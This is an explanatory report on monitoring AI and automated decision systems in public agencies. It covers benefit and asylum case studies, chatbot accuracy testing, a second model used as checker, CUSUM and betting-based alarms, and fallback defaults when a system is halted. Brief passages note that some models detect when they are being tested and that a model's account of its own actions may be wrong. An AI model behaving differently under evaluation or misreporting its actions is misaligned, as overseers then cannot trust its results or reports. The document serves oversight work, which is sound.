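`trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε`

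For a benefits agency, *a* could stand for a refusal, *g* for claimants over 55 and ¬g for all other claimants. The tool gives a warning when the two groups' refusal rates differ by more than ε, a limit the user sets.

This rule needs only the decision and the claimant's group, so it can run on the day of the decision. Another one-line rule compares false positive rates, so it also needs the true outcome, which can take a long time to learn. Baumeister and colleagues tested the tool on old records from COMPAS, an American system that predicts reoffending. Their rule had to check for new offences within two years of the prediction, so in live use it would run two years behind. A benefits agency could use the results of its reference sample instead, but for a small group that means only about 20 cases a week.

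When data is scarce, FairMon can pull an estimate towards a starting value (a prior). Suppose 2 of the first 5 claims from a small group are refused, and the agency sets a prior of 20 percent with the weight of 45 claims. By the usual formula, the estimate is (2 + 0.2 × 45) / (5 + 45), or 22 percent, instead of 40 percent. This prevents a warning based on only five claims, but it also delays a warning about a real gap. The user can calculate the rates over the whole history or over a recent period. A live monitor needs the recent period, because one bad week barely changes a rate that includes a year of fair decisions.

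Baumeister and colleagues also ran the tool on the EU's public database of content-moderation decisions. In December 2025, the Google Play Store handled over 90 percent of Italian and English cases automatically. The German share often fell below 80 percent but approached 100 percent at weekends, perhaps because fewer German-speaking moderators work then. Benefits offices have weekly patterns too, so it makes sense to compare a Monday with other Mondays.

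### Chatbots

A system that writes text has no refusal rate to measure, and its answers can be partly right. Ordinary software can still easily catch some of its errors. When Ho and colleagues tested state unemployment chatbots, Mississippi's gave the maximum weekly benefit as $275, possibly because of a failed bill that would have raised it from $235. Florida's stated an earnings rule correctly but then concluded that $7,000 did not meet a threshold of $4,500. A program that compared the amounts in each answer with a table of current rules would have caught the first error, and a calculator would have caught the second.

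Asking users is a poor substitute for checking whether answers are accurate. In Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), nearly 70 percent of people who tried GOV.UK Chat found the answers useful and just under 65 percent were satisfied, although the answers were not accurate enough for a government website. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy had risen from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent, while usefulness and satisfaction were almost unchanged at 73 and 64 percent. However, the later survey seems to have had only 45 responses, too few to detect a modest change.

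The 90 percent figure uses a strict definition of accuracy. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, and many of the "inaccurate" answers were incomplete. If the figure comes from the team's review of answers to 1,338 questions in its app trial, its margin of error is less than 2 percentage points. The chatbot answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope, so if the accuracy figure leaves out unanswered questions, about 79 percent of the questions within its scope received an accurate answer.

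Average accuracy across all topics can hide low accuracy on one of them. LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people on low incomes, describes its test of the government's chatbot in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot said that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, but in some circumstances it is. LITRG's results suggested that the chatbot was less than 90 percent accurate on tax, though the sample was much smaller. Somebody who received that answer would have had no reason to complain until a tax bill arrived.

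Test questions with known answers avoid this delay. Ho and colleagues report that the IRS, the US tax authority, set up a system of test calls to its own telephone helpline in 1988 and still uses it. In 2023 the IRS put the helpline's accuracy on tax law at 91.4 percent. An agency could put such questions to a chatbot every hour. The questions have to resemble what the public asks, which was a point of dispute between the IRS and its auditors. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect when someone is testing them, so the agency should also check a random sample of real conversations. Government Digital Service had a good opportunity to do this when it opened GOV.UK Chat to app users in March 2026. Its *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) explains that it did so without publicity, partly to observe real use.

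### The Home Office's asylum summaries

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. In a 2024 pilot, specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the ministry's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring in any wider roll-out, partly because the pilot was too small to compare outcomes for every group.

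All asylum caseworkers received the tool in April 2026, and experts now check only a sample of its summaries. They examined 203 between April and July, and 22 percent failed a first review, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. That is 45 summaries, with a 95 percent interval of 17 to 28 percent. At a second review of 56 doubtful summaries, 30 failed again. Counting only those 30 gives a failure rate of 15 percent, with an interval of 11 to 20 percent.

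Both figures are well above the pilot's 9 percent, but the tests were different. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reconstructs the marking scheme from freedom-of-information replies. A summary now fails if experts find it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for this cannot make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary, so the live failure rate might be higher still under the old test. Experts could catch more omissions by listing the key facts from the transcript before they read the summary.

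Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* objects that the Home Office checked only 0.3 percent of an estimated 70,000 summaries. The small share matters little for estimating the overall error rate, because 203 random cases from 70,000 give almost the same precision as 203 from 7,000. Whether the Home Office chose the cases at random matters more. If it did, and if every case had a summary, about 15,500 summaries would have failed the first review. Specialists removed the bad summaries in the pilot before a decision-maker saw them, but in live use nearly all of them reach decision-makers without that check.

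Other signals did not reveal most of this. Staff can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, but according to Illingworth it received seven reports in four months. Complaints are even less useful, because the Home Office does not tell asylum seekers about the tool or show them the summary.

A second tool, which searches policy information about asylum seekers' home countries, now gets less checking than it did. In April 2026 the responsible minister told Parliament that expert testing was continuing (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). Electronic Immigration Network reported that by August his successor had confirmed the testing had stopped. In October a spokesperson still said the department regularly monitors both tools' performance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Such an assurance means little without the number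 of cases checked and the number that failed.

### A second model as checker

People cannot read every answer, so some agencies use another model to check them. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes using a language model to judge answers during development, alongside expert review of conversation logs. Automated monitoring of the live service flags possible problems for people to examine.

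The checker also makes mistakes, and the agency has to measure them. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The checker catches 80 of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the 900 right ones, or 45. It has flagged 12.5 percent of the answers, although only 10 percent are wrong. An analyst who knows both of the checker's rates can correct for this:

$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false flag rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false flag rate}} = \frac{0.125 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.10$$

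To find these rates, experts must mark random samples of both the answers the checker passed and those it flagged. They must also repeat this, because the checker may catch a smaller share of new kinds of error. If an update produces another 100 wrong answers and the checker catches only 40 of them, the same formula gives an error rate of about 15 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. Such an underestimate is most likely when the checker and the chatbot use similar models, which may make the same mistakes.

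### Logged actions and silent updates

The Government Digital Service is also experimenting with AI that completes tasks for people. If a system can change a record or stop a payment, the agency needs to check its actions as well as the text it writes. The log should record each action, the claim it affected, the information the system had and the version of the model. The agency should compare the log with the payment system's records, because the model's account of its actions may be wrong. If the payment system shows 212 suspensions in a day and staff approved 209, someone needs to investigate the other three that afternoon.

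The version matters because a vendor may change a model without telling the agency. Ghosh and colleagues recommend keeping logs and version records good enough to replay past decisions and confirm that the system still produces the same output. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the agency first has to learn how much variation is normal. The imagined agency could run the same 500 archived claims through its system every night. If about 5 recommendations usually differ from the previous night's, but one night 30 do, the vendor has probably changed something. Having experts decide those 30 claims is the quickest way to find out whether the new model is better or worse.

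## Setting the alarm

Most faults are less obvious than 30 archived claims changing overnight when 5 is usual. In the imagined agency's weekly sample of 200 claims, a sound system produces about 8 wrongful adverse decisions on average, but chance can easily produce 4 in one week and 12 in the next. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how high a count should trigger action.

An alarm limit can be judged by the average time between false alarms while the system is sound and the average delay in detecting a fault. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a chapter of an online textbook on process control, gives formulas for both when the rule judges each week separately. False alarms come 1/α weeks apart on average, where α is the probability that a sound week sets off the alarm. The average detection delay is 1/(1 − β) weeks, where 1 − β is the probability that a faulty week sets it off.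 Lowering the limit shortens the delay but makes false alarms more frequent. To shorten the delay without adding false alarms, the agency has to check more cases or use a better rule.

### A fixed limit on each week's count

Walter Shewhart devised the oldest of the three rules for factories in the 1920s. The Shewhart chart plots each period's result and signals when one lies more than three standard deviations from the average (the standard deviation measures how far results usually stray by chance). For *n* cases and a normal error rate *p*, the upper limit is

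$$np + 3\sqrt{np(1-p)} = 8 + 3 \times 2.77 = 16.3$$

so the agency's alarm goes off at 17 errors or more. The lower limit falls below zero, which means that this chart cannot detect a team of experts who have stopped finding errors.

Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality* (1931) applies the rule to a year of factory records. On average, 1.1 percent of items were defective, which put the upper limit at 2.5 percent. The defect rate reached 3 percent in May. Investigators later found specific causes for at least some of the results outside the limits.

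If the alarm goes off at 17 or more errors in a week, a system working normally will trigger it in about 3 weeks per 1,000, or once in six years. If the error rate doubles to 8 percent, the alarm has a 43 percent chance of going off each week, so the average delay is 2.3 weeks. At 400 extra wrongful decisions a week, that adds up to about 920 before the alarm goes off. If the error rate rises only to 6 percent, the weekly chance is 9.5 percent and the average delay is 10.6 weeks. At 200 extra wrongful decisions a week, the smaller fault causes about 2,100 before the alarm goes off, more than twice as many as the larger one.

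These delays are averages. With the smaller fault, there is a one-in-seven chance that the alarm stays silent for 20 weeks. Doubling the sample to 400 claims would cut the average delay to between 4 and 5 weeks, but would double the experts' work.

The rule is slow because it judges each week separately. Ten weeks in a row with 13 errors would be extremely unlikely in a sound system, yet none would set off the alarm, because each is below 17. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, advises looking for such patterns even when every point is inside the limits. A person can do that by eye, but a rule that adds up the evidence across weeks is harder to dispute.

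### Adding up the excess

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far each count exceeds a reference value:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's count, $k$ is the reference value and $S_t$ is the running total, which starts at zero and never falls below it. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

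The reference value lies between the normal count and the count the agency wants to detect. R Documentation's *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1*, the manual page for a statistics program, includes the formula for counts. For a rise from 8 errors to 12, it gives

$$k = \frac{12 - 8}{\ln 12 - \ln 8} = 9.9$$

Suppose the agency sets $h$ at 10, and an update raises the error rate to 6 percent at the start of week 4.

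| Week | Errors in 200 | Errors minus 9.9 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 8 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 4 (fault begins) | 13 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 11 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 14 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 9 | −0.9 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 15 | 5.1 | 12.5 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off in the fifth week of the fault, after about 1,000 extra wrongful decisions. No single week's figure came near 17, so the fixed limit would not yet have set off an alarm. The total was last at zero in week 3, so the agency can also estimate when the fault began and make a first guess at which decisions to reopen.

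To find the average delay, Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. With $\mu$ for the true average count and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, the average number of weeks to an alarm is

$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\mu - k}{\sigma}, \qquad b = \frac{h}{\sigma} + 1.166$$

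With $\sigma$ at 2.77, $b$ is 4.78. For a faulty system with 12 errors a week, $\Delta$ is 0.76 and the formula gives 5.4 weeks. For a sound one with 8, $\Delta$ is −0.69 and the formula gives about 730 weeks. The second figure is too high because the formula assumes a symmetrical bell curve, while error counts have a longer tail on the high side. Allowing for this brings the time between false alarms down to roughly 400 weeks, still slightly better than the fixed limit.

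| | Fixed limit of 17 | CUSUM (k = 9.9, h = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 330 weeks | about 400 weeks |
| Delay for a rise to 8% | 2.3 weeks | about 2.3 weeks |
| Extra wrongful decisions by then | 920 | about 900 |
| Delay for a rise to 6% | 10.6 weeks | about 5.4 weeks |
| Extra wrongful decisions by then | 2,100 | about 1,100 |

So the CUSUM halves the harm from the smaller fault and does no worse on the larger one. These delays all exclude the days experts need to re-decide the week's claims.

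If an agency knows the error rates before and after a fault, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule with the same rate of false alarms. But the agency knows the first rate only roughly and can only guess the second. Many agencies could run CUSUM alongside a fixed limit, which is easy to explain to a minister and reacts at once to a disastrous week. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* lists control charts and CUSUM among the methods researchers already use to detect decline in medical AI.

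### Betting against the system

Both rules assume somebody checks once a week and knows the normal rate. In practice, managers and analysts check whenever they are worried. As in a pilot, repeating a standard significance test adds false alarms. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that if the testing has no end date, a false alarm becomes certain, even on a sound model.

*Who Drifted* (2026) tested monitors for pipelines where one language model grades another's output. A rolling significance test, which the paper describes as the industry default, gave false alarms on 75 percent of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67 percent from another. A calibrated method related to CUSUM reduced false alarms to 8 and 3 percent, but it detected a slight increase in the grader's leniency only 8 and 40 percent of the time. The paper's own method had a false-alarm rate of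 3 percent and detected the same change 97 and 83 percent of the time.

That method is an e-process, which works like a bet. Imagine a sceptic who starts with £1 and bets, claim by claim, that the agency's error rate is 6 percent instead of 4. When the experts find an error, her money is multiplied by 0.06/0.04, or 1.5. When they find none, it is multiplied by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 4 percent, the bet is fair:

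$$0.04 \times 1.5 + 0.96 \times \frac{0.94}{0.96} = 1$$

On average the sceptic neither gains nor loses, so her £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the chance were higher, sceptics who stopped at £20 would have more than £1 on average, which a fair bet does not allow. This bound is called Ville's inequality. Because it holds however long she keeps betting, the agency can check every hour for ten years and the chance of any false alarm is still at most 5 percent. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls a monitor valid if its probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most a chosen α for every process that fits the model of normal behaviour.

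Over the eight weeks in the CUSUM table, the sceptic's £1 falls to 14p by the end of week 3, climbs to about £5 by week 6, and reaches £31 in week 8. It passes £20 in the same week as the CUSUM alarm.

However, a sceptic who bets against a sound system for a long time is nearly bankrupt when the fault arrives. In a normal week her money falls by more than half. After a year of that, she would need about 49 weeks of 12 errors each to reach £20. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by sending in a new sceptic with £1 every week and adding up what they all have:

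$$M_t = L_t \times (M_{t-1} + 1)$$

where $L_t$ is the factor by which the week's results multiply each sceptic's money. If the agency raises the alarm when the total reaches £330, false alarms will be at least 330 weeks apart on average. On the same eight weeks, the total is £62 after week 7 and about £560 after week 8, so this rule would also have caught the fault in week 8. The price of the restarts is a weaker promise, about the average gap between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

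The rules are closely related. If the agency tracks only the sceptic with the most money, instead of adding up all the sceptics' money, the result is a CUSUM on a logarithmic scale. A week's bets break even at 9.87 errors, the same as the CUSUM's reference value. The newer methods add a guarantee that holds even when the data don't follow a bell curve, and for many kinds of measurement whose exact probability distribution nobody can specify.

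The guarantee assumes that the order of the measurements carries no information. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached such an alarm to forecasting models that correct themselves as they run, and replayed real data on traffic, weather and electricity. At the 5 percent level, at most about 7 of the 135 runs should have given a false alarm, but all 135 gave an alarm. Some of these may have marked real changes, but the alarm also went off in all 60 runs on artificial data that contained no change. The scores from the self-correcting models did not meet the assumption. When Han and Qu ran the same alarm on scores that did, it went off in at most 1 run in 60.

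A random sample of closed claims comes much closer to meeting the assumption than a daily count of refusals, where one day's figure helps to predict the next. In either case, the agency can check by running the alarm on a year or two of records from a period when the system was sound and counting how often it goes off.

### Alarms for each group

A fault that affects one group can leave the overall rate almost unchanged. Suppose a tenth of the agency's claimants are self-employed, and their error rate doubles from 4 to 8 percent while everyone else's stays the same. The overall rate rises to 4.4 percent, and the fixed limit of 17 would take about 130 weeks on average to trigger an alarm. Farran found a similar weakness in a more modern monitor, which took much longer to detect a change that affected only part of the data.

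So the group needs its own alarm. The weekly sample contains about 20 self-employed claimants, with 0.8 errors expected. The three-standard-deviation rule sets the alarm at 4 errors. This gives a false alarm in about 7 weeks per 1,000, because the distribution of small counts is skewed. NIST uses an expected count of 0.8 as its example of this problem. The alarm would detect the doubled rate after about 14 weeks, which is slow but much faster than 130 weeks.

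A CUSUM can accumulate even smaller counts. In *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, Rogerson and Yamada monitored lower respiratory infections in 287 Boston census tracts, some of which averaged one case every nine days. In one tract, four cases within six days were enough to set off an alarm because the running total had been rising slowly for months.

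The number of false alarms grows with the number of charts. If the agency tracks 20 groups on 5 measures each, it has 100 charts. If each chart gives a false alarm in 3 weeks out of 1,000, the agency should expect about 16 false alarms a year. If the charts vary independently, at least one will give a false alarm in roughly one week out of four.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of charts. Rogerson and Yamada wanted no more than a 5 percent chance of any false alarm across 287 tracts and 303 days. That required each chart to average 1,695,366 days, or more than 4,600 years, between false alarms. Even so, the charts for 58 tracts raised an alarm. Cases across the region had risen by 10 percent, so many of those alarms were probably correct.

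If the agency applied the correction by dividing its false-alarm rate of 3 in 1,000 equally among 100 charts, the limit on the main weekly count would rise from 17 to 22. A doubling of the overall error rate would then take about 12 weeks to detect instead of 2.3, and the delay would lead to nearly 5,000 extra wrongful decisions. It makes more sense to keep the main limit at 17 and reduce false alarms from the other charts.

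One way is to confirm each group alarm with a second test. When the self-employed chart reaches 4, experts re-decide 200 more claims from that group, and the alarm counts only if they find 13 or more errors. A sound system would trigger both tests in about 4 weeks per 10,000, while a system with twice the error rate would trigger the second 82 percent of the time. Another way is to average several betting monitors. Shin and colleagues prove that the average is also a valid monitor, even if the groups are related. The agency could watch only the average money of 100 sceptics, one per chart. A fault in a single group would then set off the alarm only if it made that group's sceptic 100 times richer than usual, but a fault that affected many groups would show up sooner.

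Fairness alarms raise the same problem. Suppose the agency refuses 20 percent of claims in every group and uses the rule from Baumeister and colleagues, with a limit of 2 percentage points on the gap in refusal rates. By chance alone, the gap would exceed the limit in 13 percent of weeks for a group with 1,000 claims a week, and in about 62 percent for a group with 100. The agency therefore needs a wider limit for smaller groups, or a rule that accounts for chance.

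*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) provides such a rule. A sceptic bets against the hypothesis that a system is fair as the audit results arrive, and the audit rejects the hypothesis when her money passes a preset amount. In a simple version, she pairs each claim from one group with a claim from another and ignores pairs with the same outcome. If the system refuses both groups at the same rate, the refusal in each remaining pair is equally likely to be in either group. Suppose the system refuses 24 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. If she bets about 12 percent of her money each time, she would need around 1,300 pairs, including the ignored ones, to turn £1 into £20. That takes less than two weeks for a group with 1,000 claims a week and three months for a group with 100.

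No rule can make up for too little data on the small group, but the agency can decide how small a gap to ignore. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) audits a live model one query at a time and tests for equality within a tolerance rather than exact equality. The agency would have to choose and defend that tolerance before seeing the data.

### Seasons and other expected changes

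Every alarm compares current results with what is normal, which can change with the season. Suppose the agency's error rate rises to 5 percent every winter, when seasonal workers send in complicated claims. A sample then contains 10 errors on average, and the limit of 17 gives an alarm in 24 weeks per 1,000 instead of 3. The CUSUM is affected even more. Because 10 is above the reference value of 9.9, the running total tends to drift upwards, and it would pass the threshold after about 18 weeks.

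Rogerson and Yamada let the expected count vary with the month, the weekend and a long-term trend, and adjusted the reference value and the threshold to match. For the agency, a winter reference value of 12.3 would again suit detecting a rise by half, from 10 errors to 15. Rogerson and Yamada warn that if the expected counts are wrong, alarms will reflect the poor forecast instead of a real problem. One year of samples gives the agency only about 800 cases per month, too few to distinguish a month with a 5 percent error rate from one with a 4 percent rate. The agency would need several winters to learn the pattern, and the system may have changed by then.

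Another approach is to monitor something that the season does not affect. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests only whether credit-risk models still identify the borrowers who default, regardless of how many default in a month, so a recession would not set off the alarm. A benefits agency could use the same idea for a model that scores claims for review, since the number of incorrect claims may rise in winter while the model still ranks claims well. But this alarm cannot detect a fault that raises errors evenly, so it can only supplement the count.

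*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should ignore changes that do no harm. That is sensible for a shift in claimants' ages or the wording of a form, but it does not apply to the winter rise in errors, because a winter error rate of 5 percent means 100 more people wronged every week. An agency that builds the rise into its limits no longer investigates its cause. Adjusting the alarm and hiring more winter staff would be better than adjusting the alarm alone.

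All the rules so far detect a change from the normal rate of 4 percent. If the system had made wrongful decisions at a rate of 8 percent from its first day, and the agency had taken that as its baseline, none of these rules would have triggered an alarm. The agency therefore also needs a ceiling that does not depend on the system's past performance, such as the error rate of staff working without it.

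### Choosing the limit by the harm

Setting the alarm limit at three standard deviations is a convention. According to the University of St Andrews, Shewhart recommended it because, in a wide range of industrial processes, it roughly balanced the cost of looking for nonexistent faults against the cost of missing real ones. NIST calls the usual false-alarm risk of about 2 in 1,000 "purely arbitrary" and leaves the choice to management. A balance that suited factories in the 1920s will not necessarily suit a benefits agency, where the people harmed by a missed fault do not choose the limit.

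Engineers have calculated such balances for decades. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use a model that adds up the costs of sampling, searching for a fault that isn't there, and running while faulty. They use it to find the sample size, sampling interval and threshold that keep the total low. In their example, this cut the expected cost by about 43 percent compared with an earlier design.

The imagined agency can do a simpler version, measuring harm in wrongful adverse decisions. Suppose it expects one fault a year that raises the error rate to 6 percent, and repairs it as soon as the alarm goes off. It must then decide how many wrongful decisions would be as harmful as one false alarm. If a false alarm only means extra checking by experts, the answer might be 50. If it halts the system and delays thousands of payments, the answer might be 500 or 2,000. The last three columns show the total expected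 harm per year.

| Alarm at | False alarms a year | Weeks to detect the fault | If a false alarm costs 50 | If it costs 500 | If it costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 errors | 3.1 | 2.4 | **630** | 2,030 | 6,700 |
| 14 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 720 | 1,450 | 3,880 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 940 | **1,300** | 2,490 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 1,360 | 1,530 | **2,070** |
| 17 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 2,120 | 2,190 | 2,430 |

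The conventional limit of 17 is not the best in any column. If a false alarm costs 500, the CUSUM has a total cost of about 1,150, lower than that of any fixed limit. The table also suggests using two limits, a low one that starts a cheap check and a high one that can halt the system.

The weights are the weakest part of this calculation. Nobody can measure how many late payments equal one wrongful refusal, and a claimant with savings would answer differently from one without. If faults came once in five years instead of every year, a looser limit would be better. But an agency that adopts the limit of 17 without doing the calculation has also made a judgement about the weights and the frequency of faults, one that nobody can see. Choosing how often to measure is similar, and Rao and colleagues list it among the open questions in monitoring AI.

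### Signs of a badly set alarm

An alarm that rings constantly is easy to misread. If the agency designed for one false alarm in six years and gets five alarms in a year, it should first rule out repeated failures in the system itself. If the system is working, something in the alarm's design is wrong. The baseline may be too low. Shewhart warned that limits calculated from very few results could give false signals about 5 times in 100 instead of 3 times in 1,000. The measurements may also depend on one another, as in Han and Qu's forecasts, where the alarm triggered an automatic correction. Repeated alarms kept the correction switched on until it made one burst of forecasting errors about 12 times worse. Staff who hear an alarm every week will also stop investigating it.

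The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. With the limit at 17, a sound system has an 85 percent chance of getting through a year without an alarm, but an alarm that doesn't work would also stay quiet. A common cause of this failure is a shrinking sample. If the experts fall behind and check 120 claims instead of 200, but the limit stays at 17, a doubled error rate will set off the alarm in fewer than 2 weeks out of 100. For this reason, Shewhart bases the limits in his book on the size of each sample.

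Another cause is a baseline that includes the fault. In one set of electrical measurements, Shewhart found that the standard deviation was about 40 percent larger when calculated from the whole series, including its shifts, than when estimated from small consecutive groups. Limits based on the larger figure would have been wider by the same proportion. The imagined agency would have a similar problem if it recalculated its limits every quarter from the previous quarter's data. If its error rate crept up from 4 to 7 percent over a year, the limit would rise to about 24, and the alarm would probably never go off. With the original limit of 17, the alarm would go off about one week in four at the 7 percent rate.

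Moving the limit after a result is the most serious of these faults, because it usually comes with a good explanation. For example, when the count reaches 17, somebody may point out that it was a holiday week, that two of the errors were debatable, and that 20 would be a more realistic limit. With a limit of 20, a rise to 6 percent takes an average of about 56 weeks to detect and causes about 11,000 extra wrongful decisions. Changing what counts as an error has the same effect, as when the Home Office stopped marking asylum summaries as failures for omissions.

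Limits sometimes need to change, and the agency can change them openly. Han and Qu recorded their criteria and exclusion rules, with a version stamp, before they ran anything. An agency could likewise record each limit's date, the reason for it and who approved it, and apply a new limit only to future weeks. If it also keeps calculating the old limit for a few months, anyone can see which alarms the change removed.

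## Designing the circuit breaker

When the imagined agency's alarm goes off, the agency has to limit the damage before anyone knows the cause. It could halt the whole system, but that would send 10,000 claims a week back to staff who can't decide that many without it. A smaller response is often enough, and it does less harm if the alarm is false.

### Five responses to an alarm

| Response | Trigger | Scope | Speed | Cost | How it can fail |
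|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a case for staff | Records in the claim conflict | One claim | Seconds | A few minutes of staff time | Most wrongful refusals contain nothing odd enough to flag |
| Send a class of cases to staff | A group's alarm, confirmed by a second sample | For example, 1,000 self-employed claimants a week | The same day | A third of the agency's manual capacity | The fault also affects people outside the class |
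| Suspend adverse actions only | Too many errors in the weekly sample, or a jump in refusals | 2,000 to 2,400 refusals a week | Minutes, if letters pass through a holding queue | Staff time and some overpayments | Wrongful approvals continue |
| Return to an earlier version | Trouble soon after an update | Every claim | Minutes to hours, if the agency has a working copy | Loss of whatever the update improved | The old version no longer fits the rules, or the update was not the cause |
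| Halt entirely | A security breach, or a fault nobody can contain | Every claim | Minutes | 7,000 more claims in the backlog each week | People wait for money |

In the first hours, the agency rarely knows how far a fault extends. Holding all refusals is a good first step because it covers everyone a wrongful refusal could hurt and is easy to undo. Once analysts understand the fault, the agency can narrow the hold to one class of claims or widen it to a full halt.

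Sending a class of cases to staff works only if the agency can identify the class reliably. Suppose the system mistakes some self-employed people for employees. A rule that diverts everyone the system has labelled self-employed would miss the people it was meant to protect. The agency should instead divert cases based on the claimant's own answer on the form.

Returning to an earlier version can be difficult. An agency can keep copies of its own selection criteria and prompts, but it usually cannot keep a copy of a commercial language model like the one behind ACC's HICO tool, and the supplier can withdraw that model. An old version may also apply outdated law. If the income limit rose in April, the March version will refuse people who now qualify.

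### Why "off" is not always safe

When a benefits agency stops operating, people are left without rent money and its deadlines still run, whereas a factory machine is usually safe once it stops.

In late November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took several online services offline after a cyber attack. The episode did not involve an AI failure, but it shows which parts of a service have to keep working during a halt. The department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) said regular payments would continue as normal. The 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not reach their online journals, while about 2.5 million payments a day were due to go out, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). Some claimants nevertheless reported missed or delayed payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP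 hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*.

Continuing the regular payments did not help people who needed to make a new claim or report a change. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* includes advice on backdating new claims and avoiding sanctions (benefit cuts for failing to meet conditions). Accounts were back online by 3 December, but Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, reported that access was expected to be intermittent.

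Halting a system can harm claimants if their deadlines keep running. Suppose a claimant has 14 days to return a questionnaire, and a halt takes the agency's portal offline for the last five. If a separate program still closes claims on day 14, the claimant loses the benefit for missing a deadline they could no longer meet. The circuit breaker therefore has to pause claimants' deadlines when it stops the model. The agency's own deadlines for deciding claims should keep running, because they protect claimants from delay.

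Some systems are much safer to switch off because staff still practise the older process every day. If ACC stopped HICO, staff would go back to choosing claims for review themselves. The Colorado child-protection teams could likewise have carried on without their risk score.

### A default that protects the person

For each kind of work, the agency should decide in advance what happens if nobody gives any further instruction.

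| Situation when the system stops | Default | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Someone already receives a benefit | Keep paying the last amount that staff confirmed | Overpayments, which can become debts |
| Someone with no other income makes a new claim | Check identity and make a provisional payment | Some fraud, and more debts |
| A refusal or suspension letter is waiting to go out | Hold it | Correct refusals also go out late |
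| A claimant has a deadline to reply or appeal | Extend it by at least the length of the stop | Some cases take longer |
| Someone reports that a child is in danger | Staff assess the report at once | Heavier workloads |
| A member of the public opens the chatbot | Show the official guidance and a telephone number | Longer telephone queues |

The row on new claims matters because holding a refusal protects only people who already receive money. A new claimant whose refusal is on hold has no decision and no income. Universal Credit advances show that an agency can pay people before it decides their claims, but it needs the legal power to do so. It should check whether it has that power before a fault occurs.

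Whether to pay or withhold depends on how likely the person is to qualify and how much harm each mistake does. Let *H* be the harm of withholding money from someone who qualifies, and *C* the harm of paying someone who doesn't. Paying is the better default if the probability that the person qualifies is above

$$\frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose the imagined agency treats wrongly withholding a payment as three times as bad as wrongly making one, which puts the threshold at 25 percent. In a normal week, 400 of its 2,000 refusals are wrongful, so a refused claimant has a 20 percent chance of qualifying and the refusal can stand. After the faulty update, 800 of 2,400 refusals are wrongful, so the chance rises to 33 percent and the default should switch to paying.

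The weight of three is a political judgement, and a finance ministry might prefer a lower one. The ministry's best argument is that fraudsters could learn that a halt means automatic payment and time their claims to coincide with one, or even try to cause one. Identity checks and a cap on provisional payments reduce that risk. Recovering overpayments can also hurt the people the default was meant to protect, so the agency should tell recipients at the start whether they may have to repay.

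### How much work the fallback can handle

If the agency halts the system entirely, staff decide 3,000 claims a week while 10,000 arrive. The backlog grows by 7,000 a week and reaches 28,000 after four weeks. Someone who claims at that point would wait more than nine weeks for a decision if the halt continued.

A full halt without provisional payments could easily do more harm than the fault. About 84 percent of claimants qualify (the 8,000 whom the agency normally approves and the 400 it wrongly refuses, assuming that its approvals are correct), so a four-week halt would keep about 23,500 eligible people waiting. Leaving the faulty system running for the same four weeks would have led to 3,200 wrongful refusals.

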